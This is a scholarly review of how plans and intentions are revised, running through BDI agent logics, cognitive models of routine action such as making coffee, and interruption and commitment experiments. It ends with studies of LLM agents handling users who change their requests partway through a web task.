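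A change is minimal if no dropped intention could be restored without a conflict, even if another change would drop fewer intentions. Suppose a cook intends to roast a joint in a neighbour's oven and bake bread and a tart in her own. The neighbour's oven breaks, and the joint would occupy hers for the whole afternoon. She could keep the joint and drop the other two, or keep the bread and the tart and drop the joint. Both changes are minimal, because in neither case could she restore anything without a conflict. Van Zee and colleagues give one selection function that favours whatever comes soonest. Under that function, she keeps the joint and drops the other two if the joint is due to go in first.

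The order in which an agent learns things can also matter. In another of their examples, someone intends to go to the dentist and then eat. She learns that she can't eat after the dentist, and she also decides to see a film at the time she meant to eat. If she considers both together, she keeps the dentist and sees the film. But if she first deals with the news that she can't eat, she may give up the dentist to save the meal, and then give up the meal for the film. Each change is minimal, but she ends up missing an appointment she could have kept.

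With several agents, there may be no single best repair. In *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026) consider two agents who each intend to do the same thing and then learn that exactly one of them must do it. One agent has to drop the intention, but there is no reason to prefer either. The revision therefore returns both possibilities instead of picking one arbitrarily.

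Some researchers want revised intentions to be optimal as well as coherent. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) sets out rules for revising beliefs, desires and intentions. Leask reports that these rules require an ideally rational agent to end up with intentions at least as beneficial as any others she could coherently adopt. The benefit is the value of the desires she would satisfy minus the cost of her actions. If a takeaway were worth 11 units after costs and the repaired risotto 10, such an agent would order the takeaway, no matter how much of the old plan she could have kept.

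#### Buying rice for no risotto

The postulates of van Zee and colleagues work well for the case of the missing mushrooms. A cook who intends to buy mushrooms, buy rice and then make risotto drops only her intention to buy mushrooms. She still intends to make risotto because she could buy another ingredient in the time she had set aside for mushrooms. The revision doesn't specify that ingredient, but a planner can choose one, such as peas.

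The postulates do worse when the guest doesn't eat rice. Suppose the cook has potatoes at home and decides to make gnocchi instead of risotto. She can still buy rice and mushrooms before making the gnocchi, so the last postulate requires her to buy them, even though the rice was on her list only for the risotto.

This happens because the set I contains actions and times but no record of what each action is for. Being unable to get the ingredients threatens the dish, which needs them, but giving up the dish doesn't stop her from buying the ingredients.

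The cancelled dinner raises the same difficulty. All the cook's intended actions remain possible after the guests cancel, so she goes on cooking. Van Zee and colleagues would avoid this by treating the guests' attendance as an assumption behind the intention. That works if the designer lists the assumption, but it treats her reason for cooking as something she needs in order to cook, like an ingredient.

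Bobby can't reschedule anything in a single revision either. Each intention is a pair of an action and a time, so intending to shop at five is a different intention from intending to shop at six. The postulates let an agent keep or drop an old pair but not change its time, so the planner has to supply the new one. If dinner moves from eight to nine, all the cook's intentions may therefore count as new under the logic, even though she will do the same things.

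### Removing what a lost goal supported

An agent that records why it took up each subtask can avoid buying the rice. Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, describe agents that keep a separate store of information for each subtask. The facts higher in the hierarchy that led to the subtask form its support set, which justifies it. If any of these facts leaves the agent's memory, the agent removes the subtask and everything in its store. If such an agent gave up making the risotto, it would also drop the subtask of buying rice.

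This protects an agent less well against changes to facts that it used *while* carrying out a subtask. Wray and Laird distinguish entailments from assumptions. An agent automatically retracts an entailment when its reasons no longer hold, but keeps an assumption until something in its knowledge leads it to drop the assumption. It needs assumptions in order to count, remember or reason about hypothetical cases.

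Their main example is TacAir-Soar, a system that flies simulated military aircraft. One of its pilots attacks defensively if the enemy has more planes and offensively otherwise. It has to count the planes and remember the total, because it must identify each one and leave out civilian aircraft. Suppose the enemy has one more plane than its own side, so the pilot begins a defensive attack. If an enemy plane then flees, the sides are equal and the pilot should switch. But the old total is still in its memory, so it continues defensively, while friendly planes may be relying on it to attack offensively.

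An experimental system that stacked blocks had a similar problem. The agent found an empty space on the table for a block, and another block then appeared there. Because the agent still had the space stored as empty, it would try to put its block where the other one was.

To write rules for removing such assumptions, a programmer would have to anticipate every way a change at one level could undermine an assumption at another, and TacAir-Soar has over 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten deep. Wray and Laird therefore prefer to build the protection into the agent's architecture, where it works for every task. They call the solution they implemented dynamic hierarchical justification.

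Removing a whole subtask can also discard information that is still useful. Suppose the cook has weighed out rice for six when one guest cancels. If she discards everything connected with cooking the rice, she also loses track of how salty the stock was. If she discards only what she notices is wrong, she may still cook for six. To change the quantity but keep what she knows about the salt, she would need to know which of her beliefs depended on the number of guests.

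### Waiting, pausing and giving up

Agent programming languages must also track what stage a goal has reached. A goal is pending if the agent has registered it but hasn't yet chosen a plan, and active once the agent is carrying out a plan for it. The agent may then suspend the goal, intending to resume it later, or abort it.

An agent that meets an obstacle has to choose whether to abandon its goal, keep its current plan, or find another way to reach the goal. Sardina and Padgham's *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* describes a thirsty agent who goes to a shop for soda. The soda has sold out, but there is water. In the agent language AgentSpeak, she may give up on quenching her thirst. In CANPLAN, she may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. In CANPLAN2, the successor that Sardina and Padgham designed, she buys the water.

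In CANPLAN2, the program P₁ ▷ P₂ means that the agent tries P₁ and falls back on P₂ if P₁ fails. If P₁ is only blocked, she abandons it when P₂ contains something she can do now. Otherwise she may wait, since the obstacle might go away. The cook would buy peas if the shop had any, but she might wait by the crate if the shop had no vegetables.

The language also has a way to stop her waiting forever. Given a goal of the form Goal(φ_s, P, φ_f), the agent should bring about φ_s using P and give up if φ_f becomes true. For the cook, φ_s could be "the guests have eaten" and φ_f could be "nobody is coming". She then stops laying the table when the guests cancel, without having to treat their attendance as an ingredient.

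The right φ_f depends on how committed the agent should be. Sardina and Padgham describe three standard strategies:

- A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also drops a goal that it believes impossible.
- An open-minded agent also drops a goal if the reason for it has gone.

If the guests said that they had already eaten but would still come, a single-minded cook could carry on cooking, since the guests might manage a second dinner, while an open-minded cook would probably make tea instead.

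An agent should also notice when it achieves a goal by accident. Leask imagines a Mars rover backing up to a bin to deposit some rocks. The rover slips, and one rock falls into the bin while another lands on the ground. It should stop trying to deposit the first rock, but it should pick up the second if it can, because that one still has to be deposited.

#### Reactions that belong to a goal

Agents often have rules for reacting to events, such as going to the charger when the battery is low. Programmers have usually written these rules separately from any goal. If the cook had such a rule to check the menu whenever someone mentioned an allergy, she might check it even on evenings when she had no guests.

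*Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) places the rules inside the plan for a goal. The cook would then react to the allergy only while she was giving a dinner. The agent keeps its plans in a stack, with the plan for its main goal at the bottom and the plan for its current subgoal at the top. It checks the goals from the bottom up, and if it has achieved one, it drops that goal's plan and all the plans above it, along with their rules.

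Such a rule could also cover the soup. If the cook's dinner plan included "if the stock tastes good enough, serve some as a first course", she could add a subgoal without interrupting the risotto. But someone has to write the rule beforehand, so it doesn't explain how she could think of soup for the first time at the stove.

#### Cleaning up and starting again

When one of the agents that Wray and Laird describe ends a subtask, the architecture clears the subtask's store automatically, so the programmer doesn't have to write instructions for removing each item. But if the cook gives up the risotto while the rice is cooking, she has to turn off the gas herself, and she should do so before she forgets why it was on. Dropping a goal can therefore give her a new one, such as leaving the kitchen safe.

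An agent that suspends a goal has more to remember. If the cook answers the phone while she is stirring, she has to know where to resume and whether resuming still makes sense. She can go back to stirring after a minute, but after twenty the rice may be ruined, and "continue stirring" is then the wrong instruction even though she remembered it correctly. Like the pilot's count of enemy planes, an assumption that was true when she left the stove can become false while she is away.

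### Repairing a plan or making another

An agent whose plan no longer works can repair it or plan again from its current state. *Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents* (Zanetti, Dal Moro and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot controller that can do either. The controller starts acting on part of a plan while still working out the rest, and keeps the next parts in a queue. If the planner finds a way to continue the current plan, the controller adds it to the end of the queue. If the planner finds a different plan, the controller discards the queue and uses the new plan.

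The robot commits to its next few actions, which it can't change, and simulates the rest of the plan to see whether it will fail. If the robot expects a failure during the committed actions, it can't prevent it. If it expects one later, it replans from the point where the committed actions will end. It can also combine a new goal with its current one if a single plan for both would be shorter than two plans in sequence.

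Zanetti and colleagues tested the controller on a robot that collected resources in a changing environment. The controller's plans were shorter on average than those of an earlier system that had to finish planning before it acted. The two systems differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from replacing plans instead of extending them.

Repairing a plan is often easier than making a new one, because much of the work is already done, but this is not guaranteed. The old plan might contain nothing useful, and repairing it would then be the same as planning from scratch. A method that could repair any plan could therefore solve any planning problem, so in the worst case repair is at least as hard as planning. Requiring the agent to keep as much of the old plan as possible can add work, because the agent also has to rule out repairs that would keep more.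 With ten old steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of steps that the agent might keep.

#### Measuring the change

A simple way to measure how much a plan has changed is to count the steps that appear in only one of the two versions. If π is the old set of steps and π′ the new one, the difference is:

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

Suppose the cook's plan has six steps: buy mushrooms, buy rice, make stock, cook the rice in the stock, add the mushrooms, and lay the table. In case (a), she drops the two mushroom steps and adds two pea steps, so D = 2 + 2 = 4. The gnocchi take three steps, and serving some of the stock as soup takes one.

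| Case | Steps dropped | Steps added | D | Old steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Peas for mushrooms | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| (b) Gnocchi for risotto | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 of 6 |
| (c) Soup as well | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| (d) No dinner | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 of 6 |

By this measure, changing the dish is a bigger change than calling off the dinner. The measure fairly counts the alterations to her list, but the guests would consider calling off the dinner the bigger change.

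The result also depends on how we describe the steps. If the plan had been to buy and add "a vegetable", D would be 0 after the switch to peas. Moving dinner to nine also gives D = 0 if the steps don't mention times, though it may matter more to the guests than any change to the menu.

The share of old steps she keeps depends on whether we count the steps she has already taken. Suppose she hears about the guest after buying the mushrooms and rice and making the stock. She has taken three of the six original steps and will still lay the table, so she keeps four of the six if we count past steps, but only one of the three still to come. If we count past steps, a plan becomes harder to replace the longer she has followed it, even if she is about to change nearly everything that is left.

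### Three tests for the same plan

These measures give degrees of change, but the argument from revision requires a yes-or-no answer about whether the plan is still the same. There are at least three ways to get one. We could say that a plan remains the same as long as it keeps its top goal, as long as each version is a revision of the one before, or as long as enough of its original content survives, where we take "enough" to be half.

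Some cases are harder than the four changes to the dinner. Suppose that a week before a meal, the cook plans to serve bread, soup, risotto, salad and cake, and starts shopping. Each day she replaces one of the original dishes with something else, so after five days she has replaced them all.

| Test | (a) Peas | (b) Gnocchi | (c) Soup | (d) Cancelled | Five dishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top goal | Same | Same | Same | No plan left | Same |
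| Continuous history | Same | Same | Same | No plan left | Same |
| Half the original content | Same | New | Same | No plan left | New from the third day |

A revised plan must keep more than its top goal to remain the same plan. Two cooks may both want to give their guests dinner at eight, but if one is making risotto and the other has booked a restaurant, they have different plans. A plan represents what to do to reach a goal, so something about what to do has to stay the same too.

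Requiring a continuous history distinguishes the two cooks, because neither got her plan by revising the other's. But this requirement allows too much change. The cook could revise her plan in small steps from giving her friends dinner to giving them drinks, then to meeting them in a bar, and then to going to the bar alone. Histories can also branch. If she sends her plan to her sister, who changes the risotto to gnocchi while the cook changes the mushrooms to peas, both new plans descend from the old one. They can't both be the same plan as the old one, because they aren't the same plan as each other.

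Comparing a plan's content with the original limits gradual change. When the cook replaces the third dish, only two of the original five remain, so she has a new plan. But each day's menu shares four dishes with the previous day's, so if we compare each version only with the one before it, every version counts as the same plan, just as it would if we required only a continuous history. Comparing with the original instead means that replacing a salad can produce a new plan, even though it is no bigger a change than replacing the bread, which only revised the old one.

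The cook had also settled much besides which five dishes to make. Throughout the week, she planned to cook five dishes for the same friends, at home, at eight on Saturday. These decisions affected which dishes she could choose, as Bratman would expect. She kept this broader plan and went on carrying it out, even though she replaced every subgoal in the menu. If she had also changed the guests, the place and the time, only the history of her revisions would have connected her last plan to her first.

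So it seems better to ask which parts of a plan an agent is still executing than whether she is still executing *the* plan. A part survives only if she keeps its goal and at least some of her earlier decisions about how to reach it, and those decisions still affect what she does. In case (b), the plan to give dinner at home survives and the plan to make risotto doesn't. Some cases will still be borderline, but we can describe what she kept without deciding whether to count one plan or two.

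### Who needs a test

Defenders of the view that acting is executing a plan need a test for whether a revised plan is still the same plan only if they claim that the cook executed one plan all evening. Even then, they need it only for changes that her plan didn't already provide for, such as the broad beans.

Bratman's norm of stability makes sense only if we can tell keeping an intention from replacing it. His law student, for example, still intends to earn a degree after dropping criminal law. Bratman doesn't need to decide whether the student still has the same plan overall, since he already allows parts of a plan to change separately.

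If designers put a second level of reasoning above the plan, the agent can execute one plan after another. These designers need to know how much work and disruption a change would cause more than whether the result is a new plan, because the work and disruption affect whether the change is worth making. The number of changed steps is a rough guide, but it leaves out what other people have arranged around the plan.

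Suchman doesn't need a test for whether a revised plan is still the same plan, because she doesn't explain the cook's actions by a plan that has to stay the same through revisions. Tenenbaum doesn't need that test either, but he needs a similar one for actions. If the cook gives up on the gnocchi too and orders a pizza, Tenenbaum has to say whether she is still making dinner.

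## Whether people act from stored plan hierarchies

Asking whether the cook still has the same plan assumes that she has a plan in her head while she cooks. Psychologists have tried to find out whether people have such plans when they act. In *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, Badre and Desrochers (2019) describe a common view that someone making coffee keeps the overall goal in mind, where it "runs in the background" while she sets and carries out subgoals such as grinding the beans.

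If acting is executing a plan, people need lasting states like these, because the plan has to cause what they do. Bratman's account needs them too, since the cook can't stay committed to a dinner she has no lasting representation of. On both views, her goals should normally survive a distraction, and she should be able to change a subgoal without losing the goal above it. Bratman would also expect her to pass up some slightly better offers. Suchman, Agre and Chapman allow that people remember plans, but they think people get much of the information they need by looking around. If so, hiding or moving the ingredients should disrupt the cook more than making her wait while everything stays in view.

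### Making coffee

In 1951, the psychologist Karl Lashley attacked the theory that each action in a sequence triggers the next. His main argument, as summarised in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004), was that the same action can be followed by different ones on different occasions, so an agent can't always tell what to do next from her last action alone. According to *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior*, Lashley also pointed out that people sometimes type or play an instrument too fast for feedback from one movement to trigger the next.

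Suppose someone making instant coffee stirs once after adding the coffee, again after the sugar and a third time after the cream. The sugar dissolves, so after each of the first two stirs she sees the same brown liquid and holds the same spoon, but she should reach for the sugar after the first and the cream after the second. She might notice that the lid is off the sugar bowl, but otherwise she has to remember which step she has reached. Lashley concluded that people have a schema that somehow represents the structure of the whole sequence. The argument shows only that she needs some record of what she has done or is doing.

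#### Competing schemas

In 2000, Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published a computer model of making coffee in which the schemas form an explicit hierarchy. Each schema has a level of activation. The lowest schemas represent simple actions, such as picking up a spoon, and the higher ones represent larger parts of the task, such as adding sugar. Active schemas pass activation to the ones below them, and goal units between them control when this happens. Objects in the surroundings can also activate schemas. Rival schemas, such as those for adding sugar from a packet or from a bowl when both are present, inhibit each other until one dominates.

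The model can make many of the mistakes people make. It leaves out steps if the higher schemas have too little influence on the lower ones, and repeats steps if rival schemas inhibit each other too weakly. Botvinick and Plaut call the range of errors impressive but note two gaps. People sometimes repeat a whole subtask after doing something else, which the model did only with special additions. Among patients whose brain damage disrupts everyday tasks, those who make more errors tend to have a higher proportion of omissions, and the model didn't reproduce this pattern.

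Its designers also built in the hierarchy, so the model doesn't explain how people learn one. They stipulated that a higher schema stays active until its subgoals are achieved, but they gave no mechanism for checking whether this has happened. The cook needs such a mechanism because she can't revise her plan sensibly without knowing which subgoals she has already achieved.

#### A network without schemas

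Botvinick and Plaut built a model without schemas, using a network of simple units whose connections change as it learns. Some units represent the object a simulated agent is looking at, and others represent the object it is holding. Both groups send activation to 50 hidden units, which activate units for actions such as pouring or looking at the spoon. The hidden units also receive their own activity from the previous step, so they can carry information forward. Each action changes a simulated workspace, which provides the next input.

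The network learned four ways of making coffee, which differed in whether the sugar or the cream came first and whether the sugar came from a packet or a bowl. One of them takes 37 steps. It also learned two ways of making tea and 267 single-step examples of plausible actions with the objects. At each step of training, the network produced an action, and a learning rule adjusted its connections to bring that action closer to the correct one. After 20,000 passes through the training examples, it made no errors in 300 test runs. In the 100 runs where no drink was specified, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

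Adding sugar from a packet takes the same actions in making coffee and tea, and the network's hidden units went through similar patterns of activity in both tasks. Small differences between the patterns let the network keep track of which drink it was making and whether it had already added sugar. Botvinick and Plaut also trained a version to serve three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two. In a hierarchy, a single schema for adding sugar couldn't vary the amount, and separate schemas wouldn't capture what the routines have in common. The network learned all three routines with overlapping patterns.

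With a little random noise added to its hidden units to imitate distraction, the network went wrong mostly where one subtask ends and another begins. It usually carried out a complete subtask in the wrong place, such as adding sugar twice or putting cream in tea. People's absent-minded slips are similar. William James described people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed.

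Like people, the network also tended to slip from a less familiar task into a more familiar one. When it was trained on making tea five times as often as coffee, the odds of it putting cream in the tea were 0.02. The odds were 0.07 with equal training and 0.15 when it was trained on making coffee five times as often as tea.

The network also led to a new prediction that distracting people in the middle of a subtask should cause more slips at the next transition than distracting them near the end. The network's patterns for "sugar is in" and "no sugar yet" are most alike halfway through adding the cream, so noise is most likely to confuse them then. The confusion has no visible effect until the cream is in and the network selects its next action. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested the prediction by interrupting people as they repeatedly made coffee, and the results confirmed it.

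#### Goals in the network

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, responded by comparing the network with their own model. As they describe the dispute, traditional accounts hold that schemas and goals help cause behaviour, whereas Botvinick and Plaut treat them as epiphenomenal in routine behaviour. On that view, "she is adding sugar" may describe someone's behaviour well even though no separate state for adding sugar produces it.

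*A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* argues that the network learns in an implausible way and can't account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour. The second criticism matters more for revising subgoals. In training, the network learned which actions follow which in a given context, and any instruction to make coffee came only at the first step. If the cream carton were empty, the network would have no separate goal of making the coffee milky to help it find a substitute.

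*A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to changed circumstances. Their choices depended partly on factors other than how often the steps had occurred together.

Botvinick and Plaut's claim is about routine action, though, so it could be right about the cook's stirring and still not explain what she does at the empty crate. *The Goal Circuit Model*, by Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, combines the two approaches. In this model, learned sequences, surrounding objects and intentions all affect what the agent does, and practice seems to reduce the need for intentions to control action.

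### Why hierarchical behaviour isn't enough

An observer could divide the network's behaviour into a hierarchy, with scooping and pouring as parts of adding sugar, and adding sugar as part of making coffee. But the observer would be wrong to infer that the network had a separate unit for each level, and the same inference could be wrong about people. Suppes's theorem about conditioning already gave a reason for this caution. The network gives another, because it performs an everyday task and makes mistakes that resemble human ones.

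The network does represent something about its task, because its hidden pattern carries information about the drink, and this information affects what the network does. At a point where the network had just stirred in sugar, Botvinick and Plaut gradually changed this pattern from the one for tea to the one for coffee, while keeping its visual input the same. The network's tendency to put down the spoon weakened, and its tendency to turn to the cream grew.

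Whether that amounts to representing a goal depends on how separate the goal has to be from everything else in the pattern. Anyone who thinks the cook is executing a plan needs the goal to be separate enough that she can replace the mushrooms without changing the rest of the dinner. The coffee experiments don't show whether people's goals are this separate, because a slip happens when someone loses track of her task, whereas the cook changes her subgoal for a reason.

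### Coming back after an interruption

Some of the programs described earlier keep their goals in a stack, where a goal stays unchanged until the program returns to it. Altmann and Trafton (2002) propose that people store goals much as they store other memories. Each goal has a level of activation, which fades unless something maintains it. Brudzinski (2007) lists three constraints in the theory: interference, strengthening and priming. Roughly, a goal must be more active than its competitors to direct behaviour, it takes time to become that active, and a person needs a cue to retrieve it after setting it aside.

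Altmann and Trafton simulated people solving the Tower of Hanoi, where players often have to set aside one goal to pursue another first, and the simulation fitted data from human players. They also re-examined findings that other researchers had taken to show that the mind stores goals in a special state, in particular the intention-superiority effect, in which people have easier access to things they intend to do. If goals are ordinary memories, people can forget them as they forget other things.

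To test the theory, researchers interrupt people's work on one task with another and measure how long they take to resume the first, a delay called the resumption lag. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, interrupted people as they made their moves in a related puzzle. People took extra time to return to the interrupted goal, and more time after longer or more complex interruptions. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found the same effects of length and complexity in three experiments with a different task. For interruptions of up to a minute, the delays grew in a way that fitted gradual fading of the goal in memory.

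In another series of experiments, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people resumed a task faster if they had a brief chance to prepare before the interrupting task began. People found it harder to retrieve the goal when the visual cues changed during the break. So if the phone rings while the cook is weighing rice, she should find it easier to resume if she looks at the scales for a moment before answering and her sister doesn't put them away.

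In these results, a person returning to the puzzle seems to retrieve something from before the interruption, with help from what she can see. If she kept her goals in a perfect stack, a goal would be just as easy to recover after a minute as after five seconds. If she worked out each move from scratch, she would have the same puzzle to look at after either break, so it is hard to see why the longer one should slow her down more.

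However, someone who resumes a task may be remembering a place rather than retrieving a goal. Ratwani (2008) found that people resumed very close to where they had stopped, and that a spatial interrupting task disrupted them more than a nonspatial one, so they may partly have remembered a place on the screen. Similarly, a cook might return to the left-hand pan because she remembers standing there, and work out what she was doing once she sees the rice.

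People also have to remember intentions they haven't yet begun to carry out. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the theory to these intentions and shows how seeing something relevant could bring one back to mind. Trafton and Harrison fitted their model to data from a classic experiment. On this account, a cook who means to buy cheese may forget about it all morning and remember when she passes the shop. But if nothing she sees reminds her, she may leave the cheese out of the dinner without ever having reconsidered it. She can't apply Bratman's norms for when to reopen a decision if she has forgotten that she made one.

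### Sticking to a goal

After an interruption, the original goal is usually still the best one to pursue. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined what people do when it no longer is. Participants moved a hungry character around a 15 × 15 grid to reach either of two equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible. Each restaurant was only a means to eating, so switching between them would be a change of subgoal.

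In the first experiment, a drift sometimes pushed the character off course. Fifty students played nine rounds with random drifts. In the tenth, the program waited for the first step that took the character towards one restaurant and away from the other, then put the character one square in the opposite direction. This left the restaurant the player had seemed to choose two steps farther away than the other. Thirty-five of the 50 students still went to it. Cheng and colleagues ran the same task on a model that chooses actions to maximise expected reward, with some random noise, and it switched to the nearer restaurant in all 50 runs.

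They also tested two other signs of commitment. In the second and third experiments, players came to a crossroads where two equally short routes began. One led to a single restaurant, and the other kept both within reach. In the last experiment, players collected dots. Two dots were always on the screen, and whenever a player reached one, a new one appeared.

| Participants | Situation | People | Reward-maximising model |
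|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students | Drift leaves the original restaurant farther away | 35 of 50 kept it | 0 of 50 |
| 20 students | Drift leaves both restaurants equally far away | 19 of 20 kept the original | 11 of 20 |
| Same 20 | Crossroads after four steps | 86% took the route to one restaurant | No preference |
| 31 people online | Crossroads after four steps | 64% took the route to one restaurant | No preference |
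| Same 31 | Crossroads at the start | 34% took the route to one restaurant | No preference |
| 20 students | One dot is five steps farther away than the other | 17% chose the farther dot if it was the old one, 4% if it was new | No preference for old dots |

The percentages for the crossroads are estimates from a statistical model. Another 30 people saw almost the same maps, with the restaurants moved slightly so that both routes kept both restaurants within reach. They showed no preference for either route, so the shape of the crossroads doesn't explain the result.

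The second row of the table is the clearest evidence that people retain something from their original choice. The two restaurants were equally good and equally far away, so a player who looked only at the map would have gone back to her original choice about half the time. But a single marker on a restaurant, like those Blockhead keeps on its blocks, would be enough to produce this result. The experiment with dots suggests that people may store a second target while pursuing the first, but a sequence of two targets is not a hierarchy, and the participants had also had longer to look at the old dot.

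Cheng and colleagues present the results as evidence that intention is a mental state distinct from desire. The comparison with the model is less decisive than the first row suggests, because switching goals takes no effort in the model. The detour took players two extra steps. If switching took as much effort as two extra key presses, keeping the first restaurant would be reasonable even for someone who was only weighing effort against benefit.

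Cheng and colleagues doubt that this explanation is sufficient, because rethinking a route takes little effort on a nearly empty grid. They also cite a 2022 study by Chu and Schulz, in which adults and children aged four to six chose which of two cartoon kittens to help, and tended to stick to their choice even after learning that it would cost more. Saving effort also doesn't explain why people at a crossroads right at the start preferred to keep both restaurants within reach. But it is hard to rule out that switching takes a small effort without an experiment that varies that effort.

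Another suggestion is that people act as if somebody were watching, and try to make their intentions easy to read. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* by varying the social setting across three experiments. People were more committed in front of others. They committed sooner when someone was only observing them, but later when another player was working alongside them. This fits Bratman's point that stability helps other people to rely on us, even though nobody in the original experiments was relying on the player.

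#### Not noticing the better offer

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) studied people who repeatedly had to decide whether to persist with a goal or give up their progress for a better one. Thirty people were scanned during the task, and a second study tested 26 patients with brain lesions. People often persisted too long. While pursuing a goal, they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives but stayed more sensitive to changes in the goal itself. Those who persisted most also paid more attention to things connected with their goal.

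Bratman and colleagues' compatibility filter would have roughly this effect by checking options against a plan, but here attention alone might be enough. The cook may miss the gnocchi on the next shelf simply because she is looking for rice.

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low down at the front of the brain, predicted how strongly healthy people stuck to their goals. Patients with damage there were less committed and did better at the task, so persisting was a mistake in this experiment, though it might not have been if other people had made arrangements around the original goal. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review, links the same region to choosing goals by comparing their values. The brain evidence therefore doesn't show that a commitment is stored separately from the value a person puts on her goal.

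### Which level changed

Elisabeth Pacherie's theory of intentions can be used to describe what a person kept and what she changed in such cases. Pacherie (2008) set out the theory to connect intentions with the control of movement, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) revisit it in *Intentions*. The theory has three levels of intention. A distal intention is about the future, such as the cook's intention at four o'clock to give a dinner. A proximal intention fits this to her present situation, such as her intention to take a bag of peas from this shelf. Motor intentions control the details of the movement, such as how wide she opens her hand.

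When the cook finds no mushrooms, she replaces a proximal intention and keeps her distal intention. If someone puts a basket in her way and she reaches round it, only the motor level changes. Most players in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment had to change their next few moves after the drift, but they kept their intention to go to a particular restaurant.

In *Motor Intentions*, Brozzo objects that some of what Pacherie calls motor intentions violate the constraints that intentions should meet, and identifies a narrower set that meets them. If Brozzo is right, adjusting the hand needn't count as changing an intention. That seems a good result, because otherwise the cook would be revising her intentions every time she reached for something.

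Pacherie's levels depend on how close an intention is to the movement, though, so they don't match the levels of a plan, which depend on what each intention is for. At four o'clock, the cook's intentions to make risotto and to give a dinner are both distal, although the risotto is for the dinner. When she switches to gnocchi, she changes one distal intention and keeps the other, and we still need the hierarchy of goals to say which one she keeps.

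These experiments show that people act on more than what is in front of them, and that what they carry forward can fade, depends on cues and makes them slow to switch. None of them shows directly that people store that hierarchy. A single remembered goal could explain most of these results, and so perhaps could a pattern like the one in Botvinick and Plaut's network.

A better test would remove one subgoal and keep the rest. Suppose someone has practised making white coffee until she can do it without thinking, and halfway through making a cup she hears that the drinker can't have milk. If she has stored which steps serve which subgoal, she should leave the carton closed and go on to the sugar, even the first time this happens. If she has learned only the sequence, she may open the carton anyway or lose her place.

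## How AI agents handle interrupted and redirected tasks

Researchers can test how AI agents handle interruptions more easily than they can test people, because they can stop an agent at a chosen step, change its instructions and read everything it does next. The agents in these tests are programs built around a large language model. They take a request in ordinary language and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or an email account, often over dozens of steps. The dispute is over whether users can redirect an agent only if it has an explicit plan, or also if it decides each step afresh from the record of what has happened so far.

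The best-known step-by-step design is ReAct, in which the model repeatedly writes a little reasoning, takes an action and reads the result. All of this goes into a growing record, which the model reads before each step. In a plan-and-execute design, the model first writes a list of subgoals and then works through it, changing the list if a step fails. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that both designs treat the user's first message as the complete request.

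A ReAct agent may also write down a plan, but the plan is then one more passage in its record, much as Agre and Chapman thought a plan should be one resource among others. Suppose the cook tells an assistant of this kind that a guest doesn't eat rice. Her message is added to the end of a record full of entries about risotto, and the model has to identify which earlier entries no longer apply. An assistant with an explicit plan could cross out the risotto, but it would still have to identify which other items were there only for the risotto.

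### Changing a request halfway

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six language models on 165 web tasks, which involved a forum, a code repository, a shop, the shop's management system and a map. They split each request into a first message and a later interruption, which could be of three types:

- **Addition.** The user supplies a detail that she left out. For example, she asks for a kettle and then says it must cost less than £30.
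- **Revision.** She corrects a mistake. She asks for a red kettle and then says she meant a blue one.
- **Retraction.** She withdraws a detail. She asks for a red kettle and then says the colour doesn't matter.

Zou and colleagues first ran the agent on the opening message alone until it finished. They then replayed the first 60% of its steps, inserted the interruption and let the agent continue. The table gives the results for additions.

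| Model | Tasks solved without the interruption | Tasks solved with it | Average extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 186 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 89 |

The agents took about as many actions as before but wrote more text between actions. The Claude models did most of their extra writing on tasks they failed either way. When they succeeded, they usually did so within about ten actions of the interruption.

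In one of the map tasks, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start at a place called Randyland. In the failed attempt, the agent left the old starting point in the website's form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful attempt, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering. The failure shows that an agent can have the new request in its record and still act on an old one left elsewhere, such as in a form.

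Retractions come closest to the test with the milk carton, but they are a weak version of it. Agents that never received the retraction did much better than agents that never received a revision, presumably because meeting an unnecessary requirement often does no harm. For example, someone who asked for a red kettle but no longer minds about the colour will usually still accept a red one, so an agent could often pass without dropping the requirement.

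Zou and colleagues also interrupted agents with up to three messages in a row. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 5% of the tasks with none of the messages and 42% with all three. Each message contained information the agent needed, so this increase doesn't mean that interruptions help. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three messages than with two. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop was only from 35 tasks to 34.

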